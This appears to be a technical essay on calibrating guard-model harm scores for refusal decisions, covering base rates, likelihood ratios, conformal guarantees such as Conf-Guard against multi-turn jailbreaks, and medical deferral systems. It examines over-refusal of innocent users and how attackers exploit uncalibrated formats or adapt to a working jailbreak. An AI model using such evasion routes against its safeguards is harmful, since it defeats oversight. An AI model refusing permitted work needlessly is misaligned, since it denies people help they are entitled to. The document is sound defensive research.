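With a constant score of 10%, the system answers every request. Scores of 60% for harmful requests and 50% for harmless ones separate the two perfectly, but they lead to the worst decisions because both are above the threshold, so the system refuses every request. A developer could fix this by recalibrating the scores, mapping 60% to 100% and 50% to 0%. Recalibration can't help the constant score, because it contains no information about which requests are harmful.

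*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models that predict a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, using a validation study of 2 million British patients. The models ranked patients almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk, so at the usual threshold of 20% it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2.

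Guard models are likely to need at least one correction, because their training data often contain far more harmful requests than real traffic does. Elkan shows how to convert a probability that is right when a share $b$ of cases is harmful into one that is right when the share is $b'$. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}.$$

If half the training requests were harmful but only one in 10,000 is harmful in use, a score of 90% corresponds to a 0.09% probability that the request is harmful. This conversion assumes that harmful requests in use look like the harmful ones in training, and that harmless requests look like the harmless ones. Attackers try to write harmful requests that don't look like those in training.

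### When most of the people refused are innocent

Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a classifier flags 90% of harmful requests and 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million requests, the classifier flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. A flagged request therefore has a 90 in 1,090 chance of being harmful, or about 8%.

If the loss from answering a harmful request, $H$, is 99 times the loss from refusing an innocent one, $R$, the system should refuse any request that is more than 1% likely to be harmful. It should therefore refuse every flagged request, even though about 92% of them are innocent. The 1,000 wrongful refusals cause a loss of $1{,}000R$, but blocking the 90 harmful requests prevents a loss of $8{,}910R$. The system should answer requests without a flag, because only about one in 100,000 is harmful.

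Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, analyses the same arithmetic for tools that predict whether defendants will commit violence if a court releases them before trial. The likelihood ratio is the rate at which a tool flags true cases divided by the rate at which it flags the others, which is 900 in the example above. Multiplying the odds before the flag by this ratio gives the odds after it. A flag therefore justifies refusal only if

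$$\text{LR}>\frac{R}{H}\times\frac{1-b}{b},$$

where $b$ is the share of requests that are harmful. For one in 10,000 and $H=99R$, the ratio must be at least 101.

Real classifiers can fall short of that. In *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), a fine-tuned safety classifier set to flag 1% of safe inputs caught 40.0% of unsafe ones, and only 13.8% when it reasoned before answering. The better result is a likelihood ratio of only 40. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, a request flagged by that classifier would have a 0.4% chance of being harmful, and the system should answer it. Recalibrating the scores would not change this. Pollanen proves that any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the likelihood ratio at each corresponding threshold unchanged.

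Pollanen's own benchmark is stricter than the cost rule. It requires a "high risk" label to be correct at least half the time, by analogy with the legal standard of "more likely than not". When 3% of defendants go on to be arrested for violence, meeting it takes a likelihood ratio of about 32, and published evidence puts current tools at roughly 2 to 6. Refusing a chemistry question from someone who is 92% likely to be innocent would fail this benchmark, but it is acceptable because a refused answer is a much smaller loss than a stay in jail. This argument works only while refusals do little harm. If a flag also led to a closed account or a report to the police, $R$ would be far larger and a probability of 8% might no longer be enough to justify refusing. A refusal at 8% also should not include an accusation, because it would usually be false.

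The cost rule also adds up costs regardless of who bears them. Suppose specialists such as toxicologists send 1% of harmless requests but receive all the false refusals. If the overall false refusal rate were 0.1%, theirs would be 10%. Pollanen models a similar effect in policing. If two groups offend equally often but heavier policing gives innocent members of one group more recorded "risk factors", tools that count those factors are less accurate when they flag members of that group. Technical vocabulary could act as a risk factor for people whose jobs require it. A developer could give specialists a higher $R$ or verify them, but would not see the need for either from the average false refusal rate.

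Unequal treatment can also mean weaker protection. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested Llama Guard models on prompts asking for misinformation, all of which the models should have flagged. Llama Guard 3 flagged fewer than 10% of the prompts in Igbo, while rates in other languages often exceeded 30% to 50%. A single threshold for the guard's score would mean something different in Igbo than in those languages.

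### What the probability describes

The examples so far have called requests "harmful" without specifying whether that means that answering breaks the developer's policy, that the user has bad intentions, or that somebody gets hurt as a result. These can have very different probabilities. If a user requests a convincing phishing email, there might be a 95% chance that answering violates the policy but a 40% chance that the user intends fraud, since some people who ask train office staff to spot such emails. There might be only a 1% chance that the answer leads to a theft that would not otherwise have happened.

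$H$ must measure the damage from the same event whose probability is $p$. If $p$ is the chance of a theft, $H$ is the damage from a theft. If $p$ is the chance of a policy violation, $H$ is the average damage per violation, which is much lower because most violations hurt nobody. A developer who multiplied the 95% chance of a violation by the damage from a theft would overstate the expected harm 95-fold.

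The choice of event also changes the base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) puts malicious queries at roughly 8% of real traffic. If the classifier from the previous example had the same error rates when detecting malicious queries, about 99% of its flags would be correct, compared with 8% in that example. Pollanen describes a similar problem in criminal justice, where 20% to 30% of defendants are re-arrested for any offense but only 2% to 5% for violence. Evaluating tools on re-arrest for any offense makes them look better at predicting violent re-arrest than they are. A guard model that accurately detects policy violations could likewise be poor at identifying the few requests that lead to serious damage.

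The cost rule concerns damage, which developers can seldom observe. They can pay people to label policy violations, so in practice they will calibrate $p$ for violations. $H$ must then include an estimate of the damage that results from a violation, and no calibration test checks that guess.

Even once the event is defined, there may be no single correct probability of it for one person. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) surveys what such a probability could mean and concludes that it is always relative to some body of information. Two weather forecasters can give different chances of rain for the same day. Similarly, a guard model that reads one message might give 0.3% where another that reads the whole conversation gives 5%, and both could be calibrated. The second estimate is more useful, but neither is the user's true risk.

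### Severity and likelihood in current refusals

Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, tested whether models already refuse in line with expected harm, which they define as severity multiplied by the probability that the user carries out the harmful act after receiving the answer. As a proxy for that probability, they used "execution cost", the skill, equipment, time and other resources the act requires, and assumed that acts that require more of these resources are less likely. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, rated both severity and execution cost on scales of up to 5. Writing a threatening message has the lowest execution cost, and developing a biological weapon has the highest.

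They then measured how often a related model answered requests from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe prompts. If refusals followed expected harm, the model would refuse acts with low execution costs more often than equally severe acts with high ones, but it refused them less often. Among requests at severity level 3, it answered 6.9% of those with the lowest execution cost, about 1% of those at the next two levels, and none at the highest. Chen and colleagues call this "inverse risk calibration", although they compared refusal rates and did not test any stated probabilities. They also found that harmful prompts in two large collections of real conversations had average execution costs of only 1.35 and 1.13, lower than in the usual safety benchmarks, so the model was least likely to refuse the kinds of threats people asked about most.

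To see what drives refusals, Chen and colleagues trained a probe on the activations of Llama 3.2 3B to tell requests it refuses from requests it answers. In the last layer, the probe classed about 10% of the least severe prompts as refusals and about 80% of those at severity levels 3 and 5. Execution cost had no such steady effect. The share classed as refusals was above 60% at the lowest cost level, just over 40% at the next two, and about 80% at the highest. Chen and colleagues infer that the model has no distinguishable internal representation of cost, but a probe trained on refusal can only show that the refusal signal does not rise or fall steadily with cost. A probe trained to predict cost might find such a representation.

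More importantly, execution cost is a poor proxy for how much difference an answer makes. Anyone can write a threatening message without help, so refusing to write one prevents little harm. A difficult act may be unlikely, but expert help could make it much more likely. If $H$ and $p$ concern the extra harm from answering, it could therefore be correct to refuse help with difficult acts more often. The two ratings also overlap, since the instructions for rating severity mention the expertise required and real-world feasibility. Multiplying them does not give an expected cost, because the scales are ordinal and level 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as level 2. The study provides evidence that refusals depend much more on severity than on ease of execution, but it does not establish whether this is a mistake.

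### Checking a small probability

A test of $p$ is only as reliable as its labels. When Chen and colleagues compared their model's cost ratings with human ones on 115 prompts, the ratings matched exactly 68% of the time and were within one point 96% of the time. For a separate judge of whether responses were useful, they kept only the 253 examples on which all three annotators agreed. These labels are clean, but accuracy on them is weak evidence of accuracy on disputed examples.

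When harm is rare, a small rate of labelling errors can make a calibrated score much too high. In the earlier example of a million requests, 100 of them harmful, suppose that raters find all 100 but also mark 0.5% of the harmless requests as harmful. Their 99.5% accuracy would be excellent for most purposes, but they would produce about 5,000 false labels, so 98% of the requests marked harmful would be harmless. A score calibrated to these labels would be about 50 times too high on average, and a test using the same labels would not reveal the error.

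Even with perfect labels, there would be too few harmful requests. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample would need about 2 million labelled requests to include 200 harmful ones. Labelling only flagged requests would take far less work, but it would miss the harmful requests that received low scores, which are needed to check whether the threshold for answering is safe.

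Weather forecasters have the same difficulty with extreme events. *Radar Maxima* (2025), which evaluates heavy rain forecasts, explains that a single outcome cannot prove a probability between 0% and 100% right or wrong. Even a full year of forecasts gave limited evidence about heavy rain, and less at higher thresholds. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) studies how to correct such forecasts and finds that leaving them uncorrected can be better when the calibration data contain few extreme cases.

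Severity needs to be checked separately from probability. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) separates the probability of passing a high threshold from the distribution of outcomes beyond it. A harm score could accurately estimate how often users cause serious injury and still badly underestimate how many people a serious case injures. For the worst cases, such as an attack with a biological weapon, developers hope never to have any data, so they could not use outcomes to confirm that a request scored at one in two million belongs below the one-in-a-million threshold. The threshold is therefore a choice about how cautious to be. A developer can respond by acting on the highest plausible value of $p$, though this causes more false refusals.

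Refusing a request also prevents anyone from learning what the user would have done with the answer. Even when the system does answer, the developer rarely hears what happened next.

### Averages and the cases an attacker picks

Even a score that passes every calibration test can be badly wrong about particular requests. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns a group of patients a 60% risk of cancer. If everybody in one half of the group has cancer and only 20% of the other half do, the average is 60% and the classifier is calibrated, but the figure is wrong for every patient.

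They call the resulting loss the grouping loss. Let $Q$ be the true probability of harm given everything in the request, and let $C(S)$ be the average of $Q$ among requests with the same score $S$. The expected squared error between the score and the true probability then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(S-Q)^2\bigr]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(S-C(S))^2\bigr]}_{\text{calibration loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(C(S)-Q)^2\bigr]}_{\text{grouping loss}}$$

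Calibration makes the first part zero but does not limit the second, the grouping loss. Because $Q$ is unobservable, Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimated a lower bound on this loss by dividing requests with similar scores into regions and comparing how often the event occurs in each. They found grouping loss in standard vision and language models, notably under distribution shift.

This loss means that some ordinary users receive worse decisions than they could have, and an attacker can exploit it. Suppose that 10,000 requests score 0.5% and that 50 of them are harmful, so the score is calibrated. With a refusal threshold of 1%, the system answers them all. But 100 of these requests share an unusual format, and 40 of those are harmful, compared with only 10 of the other 9,900. Anyone who discovers the format can get harmful requests scored at 0.5%, even though 40% of the requests in that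 format are harmful. If attackers then send 1,000 more harmful requests in that format, the share of harmful requests among all those scored at 0.5% rises to 9.5%, and the system still answers them.

This would not happen under what Van Calster and colleagues call strong calibration, where predicted risks match observed rates for every combination of inputs. They consider it utopian even for medical models with few predictors, and a text prompt can vary in far more ways. A weaker property, multicalibration, requires calibration within every subgroup that an efficient procedure can identify. It could correct the scores for the unusual format if the calibration data contained enough examples of it, but an attacker has good reason to look for formats missing from the data.

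## Guarantees from selective and conformal prediction

Selective prediction and conformal prediction let a developer choose a threshold on a harm score without trusting the score's exact values. Both methods use labelled cases held out from training to find a threshold that keeps the error rate within a stated limit. They work with any score, even a badly calibrated one, and the developer doesn't need to know how the score works or what the data look like. However, new cases must come from the same source as the labelled ones.

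### Coverage and selective risk

Suppose a guard model receives 1,000 requests, gives a verdict on 800 of them and gets 16 of those verdicts wrong. Its coverage, the share of inputs on which it gives a verdict, is 80%. Its selective risk, the error rate among those inputs, is 2%. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define both quantities for a classifier $f$ and a selection function $g$, which is 1 when the system gives the verdict and 0 when it withholds it:

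$$\phi=\mathbb{E}[g(X)],\qquad R=\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)\bigr]}{\phi}$$

Here $\phi$ is the coverage, $R$ is the selective risk, and $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. The averages run over the whole population of inputs.

Raising the confidence threshold for giving a verdict lowers coverage and usually lowers selective risk. The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold. At full coverage, selective risk equals the ordinary error rate. A classifier that withholds every verdict makes no errors, so a low selective risk means little unless coverage is also reported.

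El-Yaniv and Wiener asked what share of inputs a classifier can label if it must never be wrong. They assumed that some rule labels every input correctly. If that rule is on a finite list, the classifier can label an input only when all the rules on the list that fit its training data agree, and the share of inputs it skips shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of training examples. With infinitely many candidate rules, even simple linear ones, it must skip every input from some populations. No rule can label every request correctly by harmful intent, because a curious student and a poisoner can send the same words. A guard will therefore make some errors, and the developer needs a way to limit them.

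### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, start with a trained classifier, a confidence score and $m$ held-out labelled examples. The developer chooses a target for the selective risk and a small probability $\delta$ of missing it. The algorithm tries a threshold, counts the $n$ examples whose confidence reaches it and the $e$ errors among them, and solves this equation for $b$:

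$$\sum_{j=0}^{e}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{j}(1-b)^{n-j}=\frac{\delta}{\lceil\log_2 m\rceil}$$

If the true error rate were $b$ or higher, $e$ or fewer errors would be very unlikely, so $b$ serves as an upper limit on the selective risk. The algorithm tries a lower threshold to gain coverage when $b$ is below the target, and a higher one otherwise. Each step halves the remaining range, so the search takes about $\log_2 m$ steps. Dividing $\delta$ by the number of steps ensures that all the limits hold simultaneously with probability at least $1-\delta$.

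Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with $\delta=0.001$. The table shows results for the ResNet-50 network, which made five guesses per photograph and was scored as correct if one of them was right.

| Target for selective risk | Selective risk on test images | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.85% | 38% |
| 2% | 1.89% | 59% |
| 5% | 4.64% | 88% |
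| 7% | 6.29% | 95% |

The method met every target. When the network had only one guess, a 2% target reduced coverage to 26%.

The number of held-out cases restricts how low an error rate the method can guarantee. For a single threshold fixed in advance, about 300 verdicts without an error support an upper limit of 1% with 95% confidence. A limit of one in a million would take about 3 million error-free verdicts, which rules out this kind of guarantee for the tasks that Anthropic considers most dangerous.

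Selective risk also counts false positives and false negatives together. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a guard that calls everything harmless has a selective risk of 0.01% at full coverage. It would meet almost any risk target while missing every harmful request. Geifman and El-Yaniv list separate control of false positives and false negatives as an open question.

### What limits a selective classifier

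A guarantee says nothing about how much coverage will remain. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real classifiers with an ideal one that accepts all its correct verdicts before any of its wrong ones. If the classifier is right on a share $a$ of all inputs, the ideal accuracy at coverage $c$ is

$$\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c\le a\\ a/c & \text{if } c>a.\end{cases}$$

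A guard that is right 80% of the time could in principle give verdicts on 80% of requests without an error. At 90% coverage, at most 89% of its verdicts could be right.

Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap between real and ideal performance to five sources. Some inputs are unpredictable, and the classifier may be too simple for the task. Its confidence may rank wrong verdicts above right ones. A small test set adds random error. The fifth is practical problems, mainly imperfect training and distribution shift.

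Recalibration does little to change the ranking, because rescaling scores without reordering them leaves the same verdicts accepted at each level of coverage. Temperature scaling can reorder scores slightly when there are many labels, but not when the only labels are "harmful" and "harmless". In experiments with three image classifiers, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling lowered ECE but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it changed which verdicts ranked highest.

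One can test for ranking error by training a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. If the second model predicts them better than the first model's own confidence does, the ranking can be improved. *CorrectGuard* applies the same idea, using an additional model to estimate whether a guard's verdict is correct.

Rabanser and Papernot also corrupted test images to simulate distribution shift. As the corruption became more severe, accuracy fell further below the ideal at the same coverage, so the classifiers were making more of their errors with high confidence. Withholding uncertain verdicts helps least when errors are confident, and an attacker has an incentive to cause such errors.

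### Deriving a conformal guarantee

Conformal prediction can bound how often a guard misses a harmful request, the error that matters most for refusals. The usual version, split conformal prediction (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*), produces a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. When the set contains both "harmful" and "harmless", the guard in effect abstains. But if harmful requests are rare, a guard can reach the chosen probability by always answering "harmless", so it makes more sense to calibrate on harmful requests alone.

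Let $\gamma$ be the share of harmful requests that the system must block. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a safety score $s(x)$, where a lower value means that request $x$ looks more harmful. Any function will do, provided that the choice doesn't depend on the calibration cases.
2. Collect $n$ harmful requests as a calibration set and compute their scores $S_1,\dots,S_n$.
3. Let $k=\lceil (n+1)\gamma\rceil$ and set the threshold $\hat q$ to the $k$-th smallest of these scores. If $k$ is greater than $n$, set $\hat q=\infty$.
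4. Block every new request whose score is at or below $\hat q$.

The guarantee follows from exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint distribution. If the requests are exchangeable, so are their scores. Consider a new harmful request with score $S_{n+1}$, and suppose for simplicity that no two scores are equal. Among all $n+1$ scores, the new one is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. The system blocks the request exactly when its score is among the $k$ smallest, so

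$$P(S_{n+1}\le\hat q)=\frac{k}{n+1}\ge\gamma.$$

Tied scores can only raise this probability. Using $n+1$ instead of $n$ accounts for the new case, which could have the highest score.

The proof does not assume that the score $s(x)$ separates harmful requests from benign ones. If $s(x)$ were a random number, the procedure would still block at least 95% of harmful requests at $\gamma=0.95$, but it would also block about 95% of all requests. Setting $\hat q=\infty$ satisfies the guarantee by blocking everything. A score that separates the two classes better gives the same guarantee with fewer false refusals, so whether the system is usable still depends on that separation.

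The probability $\gamma$ is also an average over the random draw of both the calibration set and the next harmful request. A developer has only one calibration set, and the probability for that set may be worse than $\gamma$. The guarantee does not hold separately for each topic or style of request. A system could block 99% of requests about weapons and 60% of those about fraud, and still reach 95% overall if most of the calibration requests concern weapons.

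Calibrating a conformal threshold on harmful requests alone has one advantage over using a calibrated probability of harm. If attacks become ten times as common but stay of the same kind, a previously calibrated probability will be too low, while the threshold will still block the same share of attacks, although ten times as many will get through.

### Limiting the average harm

Some missed requests are much worse than others. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method from the chance of an error to the average size of a loss. Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss on case $i$ when the threshold is $\lambda$, where a higher threshold is stricter and never increases the loss. Let $B$ be the largest possible loss and $\alpha$ the average loss that the developer will accept. The rule is to use the least strict threshold that satisfies

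$$\frac{L_1(\lambda)+\dots+L_n(\lambda)+B}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

The extra $B$ treats the unseen case as if it had the worst possible loss, so the threshold is at least as strict as the one a developer would choose after seeing all $n+1$ cases. Under exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so its expected loss is at most $\alpha$. If the loss is 1 for a missed case and 0 otherwise, the rule reduces to split conformal prediction. In one test with 4,000 calibration images, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of objects that an image classifier left out, and the share averaged 9.96% over 1,000 random splits of the data.

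For refusals, the loss could be the severity of the harm when the system answers a harmful request, and zero when it blocks one. $B$ must then be at least as large as the worst harm that any answer could do. If that harm is 1,000 times the acceptable average, the developer needs at least 999 calibration attacks before any threshold that doesn't block everything can qualify, even if none of those attacks gets through. For something like a biological weapon, the ratio could be far larger, and nobody knows its value.

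The method also cannot limit the combined loss from harmful answers and false refusals. A stricter threshold reduces harmful answers but increases false refusals, so the combined loss can rise, whereas the proof requires a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to $B$. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) finds that the condition matters only because it makes the choice of threshold stable, meaning roughly that leaving out one case does little damage. Other losses could qualify if a developer can establish stability another way.

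### Applying the guarantee to jailbreaks

*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) applies conformal prediction to jailbreaks that unfold over several turns of a conversation. Its method is a special case of conformal risk control and of the *Conf-Gen* framework (2026), which extends conformal risk control to generative models.

Conf-Guard computes a safety score after every turn and halts the conversation as soon as the score is at or below a threshold $\lambda$. The main version scores each response before the user sees it, so halting in time means the user never sees a harmful response. Another version uses less compute because it decides whether to halt based on the prompt, before the model responds. It has to halt at the first malicious prompt.

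To set the threshold, a developer needs malicious conversations with labels that mark the first harmful response. For each conversation, the developer takes the lowest safety score up to and including that response. Conf-Guard halts the attack in time exactly when this minimum is at or below the threshold, so the four-step procedure applies with these minimums as the scores. If the model refuses throughout, the attack counts as halted in time regardless of what the guard does.

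At $\gamma=0.95$ with 60 calibration attacks, the threshold must halt at least $61\times0.95=57.95$ of them in time, so 58. With 15 attacks, it would have to halt $16\times0.95=15.2$, which is more than there are, so the rule halts every conversation before the first response. Avoiding this takes at least 19 calibration attacks, and with exactly 19 the threshold must halt all of them. Zhang and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds for a calibration set of any size and call Conf-Guard viable with very few attacks. That is reasonable for modest values of $\gamma$, but a developer with 15 attacks who wants 95% protection could not let the model respond to any user.

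In the same example, averaging over calibration sets hides how much the result varies from one set to another. With 60 attacks and no tied scores, about 42% of possible calibration sets produce a threshold that lets more than 5% of future attacks through, and about 5% produce one that lets more than 10% through. A developer who wanted 95% confidence that the threshold stops at least 95% of future attacks, the kind of assurance Geifman and El-Yaniv offer, would need one that stops all 60 calibration attacks. Larger sets reduce the variation. The standard deviation of the share of attacks stopped is almost 3 percentage points with 60 attacks and about 1 with 416, the size of most of the calibration sets in the study.

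### How well Conf-Guard worked

No existing dataset had everything the method needs, so Zhang and colleagues generated conversations with language models. One model played the attacker, using 13 known strategies on 10 topics, and another responded. In the GPT set, GPT-4.1 attacked GPT-5. The Gemini set paired two Google models. A third set combined multi-turn attacks written by human red-teamers, with new responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and harmless conversations from real chatbot users. Each set also had a version in which the responding model was instructed to comply with the attacker's last request, so that stopping the attack depended on the guard.

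Conf-Guard uses safety scores from existing guard models and a score for how unlike ordinary conversation a turn is, based on its average distance from the five most similar harmless turns. Some versions added the two scores. Others applied a threshold to each score and halted either when at least one score crossed its threshold or only when both did.

Across 78 combinations of dataset, classifier and setting, Zhang and colleagues found no violation of the guarantee beyond small dips that chance could explain. This is weaker evidence than 78 independent tests would provide, because many of the combinations shared the same conversations. The theorem also already predicted the result, since the calibration and test conversations came from the same dataset and were exchangeable by design. The experiment shows that the method works as intended when the data are exchangeable, but not whether real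 attacks satisfy that assumption.

It is more useful to know how many attacks get through at a tolerable rate of false refusals, so the table uses thresholds at which the guard halts 5% of harmless conversations. It compares WildGuard, an existing guard model, with the version of Conf-Guard built on it. The last column gives $1-\gamma$, the highest failure rate that the conformal guarantee allows at that threshold.

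| Attacks | Not halted in time, WildGuard alone | Not halted in time, Conf-Guard | Limit under the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5.8% | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT, compliant model | 3.8% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Human | 34.9% | 19.8% | 42.5% |
| Human, compliant model | 62.9% | 47.2% | 55.5% |
| Human, judged from prompts alone | 69.8% | 61.6% | 74.5% |

The 3.4% in the second row is above its limit of 3.0%, but the difference is less than one conversation out of 208.

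Conf-Guard stopped nearly all the synthetic attacks and far fewer of the human ones. Human attacks may be harder to recognize, but the harmless conversations differed too. Real users' messages are probably more varied than model-written ones, and allowing for that variety requires a looser threshold. The human test set was also small, with 86 attacks and 86 harmless conversations in the default version. A 5% false refusal rate is therefore about four conversations, and the 19.8% has a margin of error of nearly 9 points.

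The guarantee for human attacks is weak even if it holds. It limits attack success to 42.5%, so at least 57.5% of attacks should fail. But about 49% of attacks in the same test set failed without a guard, because the model refused or gave a harmless response. With false refusals capped at 5%, the developer can guarantee only about 9 percentage points more than that. The guard did better in practice than its guarantee, partly because this version halts only when both scores indicate that it should, and combines them with a cautious correction. Allowing false refusals on 15% of harmless conversations reduced attack success to 10.5%, which is still about twice what a guarantee at $\gamma=0.95$ would allow.

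The 61.6% figure for prompts alone is based on a stricter standard because it counts every conversation that continued past the first malicious prompt. Users saw a harmful response in only about 34% of the conversations in that test. Even so, waiting for the response before judging clearly helped.

The improvement over WildGuard came from the better safety score. Conformal calibration sets the balance between missed attacks and false refusals, but cannot improve the trade-off itself. The thresholds in the table also depended on the test results. Zhang and colleagues say that a developer should fix $\gamma$ in advance according to how much risk is tolerable, and then accept the resulting false refusal rate.

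All these figures depend on labels that the attacking and responding models assigned. Three people checked a tenth of the attacks in three of the datasets and agreed with the machine labels 95.5% of the time. Some labels are still debatable. In one published example, the first response labelled as a jailbreak describes how sports fans set off fireworks outside a visiting team's hotel to spoil the players' sleep. A method guaranteed to stop 95% of the responses labelled as jailbreaks could therefore stop a smaller share of those that would help someone do serious damage.

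### Whether attacks are exchangeable

Zhang and colleagues argue that readers easily mistake exchangeability for a stronger assumption than it is. It requires only whole conversations to be exchangeable, not the turns within them, so an attacker may change tactics after every response. They describe a finite pool of attackers, with one drawn at random for each conversation, and suggest that a developer could approximate this by hiring randomly selected red teams.

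The argument about turns is correct. The guarantee holds even when an attacker adapts within a conversation, as long as attackers in the calibration set adapted in the same way.

When a developer calibrates on red-team conversations, the number of independent attackers matters more for attacks by new people than the number of conversations. Suppose a developer hires 10 teams and records 40 conversations from each. Conversations by the same team will resemble one another, so a new attack from an eleventh team is not exchangeable with the 400 on file, even if all eleven teams come from the same pool. Using one conversation per team would restore exchangeability but leave only 10 calibration cases, too few for any guarantee at $\gamma=0.95$ except by halting everything.

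The harder condition to meet is that the pool stays fixed. Red-teamers work for pay during a test period, while real attackers choose whether to attack, how often and with which method. If one of 20 equally common methods always succeeds and the rest always fail, the system stops 95% of attacks. Once people learn which method works, they have no reason to use the other 19. The guarantee does not cover this change or limit the chance that someone succeeds after repeated attempts. The experiments do not test the change either, because the attackers had no chance to learn from being halted. The synthetic attackers talked to the responding model and the human attacks came from an existing collection, so nobody had adapted either set of attacks to defeat the guard.

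Zhang and colleagues acknowledge new jailbreak techniques as a main limitation. To test their effect, they calibrated on 10 of their 13 attack strategies and tested on the other three, using the Gemini set with the compliant model. The guarantee held in most cases but failed in some, for example when the safety score used a classifier called LlamaPromptGuard-2. They conclude that the method can be quite robust to such shifts. But the test was mild, because the same model wrote the attacks in both groups and had no information about the guard. Failures under those conditions suggest that a developer should not count on the stated $\gamma$ when a new technique appears.

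A developer can at least watch for signs that the pool has changed. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal methods to test whether a stream of attacks still matches any known source. Its two detectors recognized 46% and 65% of the new sources.

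## Selective prediction in diagnostic medicine

Diagnostic medicine is an easier setting for selective prediction than refusal. Patients don't try to fool the classifier, so new cases are more likely to resemble the calibration cases, and doctors often learn later whether a diagnosis was right. Many of the studies concern breast cancer screening, where an AI model scores each mammogram for how likely it is to show cancer. If the score is very low, the woman gets the all-clear without a radiologist looking at the exam. If it is very high, the screening programme recalls her for further tests. Radiologists read all the other exams.

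### When the clinician is more likely to be right

An early example is CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues first described in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2022), published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. CoDoC is an add-on to an already trained diagnostic model. Setting it up requires past cases, each with the model's score, the clinician's verdict and the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy.

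A plain confidence threshold considers only how sure the model is. CoDoC also considers how well clinicians do on cases with the same score. Suppose that the score $z$ is above the model's cut-off, so the model's verdict is cancer. It then matters who decides only if the clinician would clear the patient. Following the model catches a cancer if the clinician is wrong and causes a false alarm if the clinician is right. The advantage of following the model therefore comes down to

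$$A(z)=\lambda\,f(z,\text{clear}\mid\text{cancer})-(1-\lambda)\,f(z,\text{clear}\mid\text{no cancer}).$$

Here $f(z,\text{clear}\mid\text{cancer})$ is how often, among patients with cancer, the model gives the score $z$ and the clinician clears the patient. The weight $\lambda$ sets the importance of sensitivity (the share of cancers detected) relative to specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared). A similar formula covers scores below the cut-off. CoDoC follows the model where the advantage is positive and defers to the clinician where it is negative. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) explains that the model usually decides at very low and very high scores, and the clinician decides in between.

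The frequencies in the formula are hard to estimate because cancer is rare. For British mammograms, the team fitted CoDoC on 12,169 cases, of which only 243 were cancers. With so few cancers, many pairs of thresholds do equally well on past cases, and it is unclear which will do best on new ones. CoDoC smooths the frequencies before comparing them, which leaves a single pair.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 women screened in England between 2012 and 2015, of whom 414 had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. In British programmes, two readers assess each exam and sometimes ask for a third opinion. The team reports that CoDoC, deferring to this process, would have produced 25% fewer false positives without missing more cancers, and would have cut clinicians' reading by 66%. In their detailed results, specificity was 96.9%, compared with 96.1% for the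 human readers, which implies a reduction in false positives nearer 20%. Sensitivity was about 68% either way, which is low partly because the count includes cancers found up to three years after the exam.

In screening chest X-rays for tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with only three of five commercial models. With the other two, no deferral rule based on the score could have significantly improved results. Deferral helps only if the score separates cases on which the model is more accurate from cases on which the clinician is. Some of the gains also rest on few patients. In one American dataset, CoDoC detected 96.7% of cancers and the AI model alone detected 86.7%, a difference of three cancers in a test set with about 30.

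### Letting AI read mammograms only when it is confident

Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands used a model that outputs a probability of cancer and a measure of that probability's uncertainty. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes the study, which covered 41,469 exams of 15,522 Dutch women from 2003 to 2018. The team chose thresholds using data from half of the women and tested those thresholds on data from the other half. When the uncertainty was low enough, the team's strategy used the model's result. Otherwise it used the reading of two radiologists, who read every exam in the Dutch programme.

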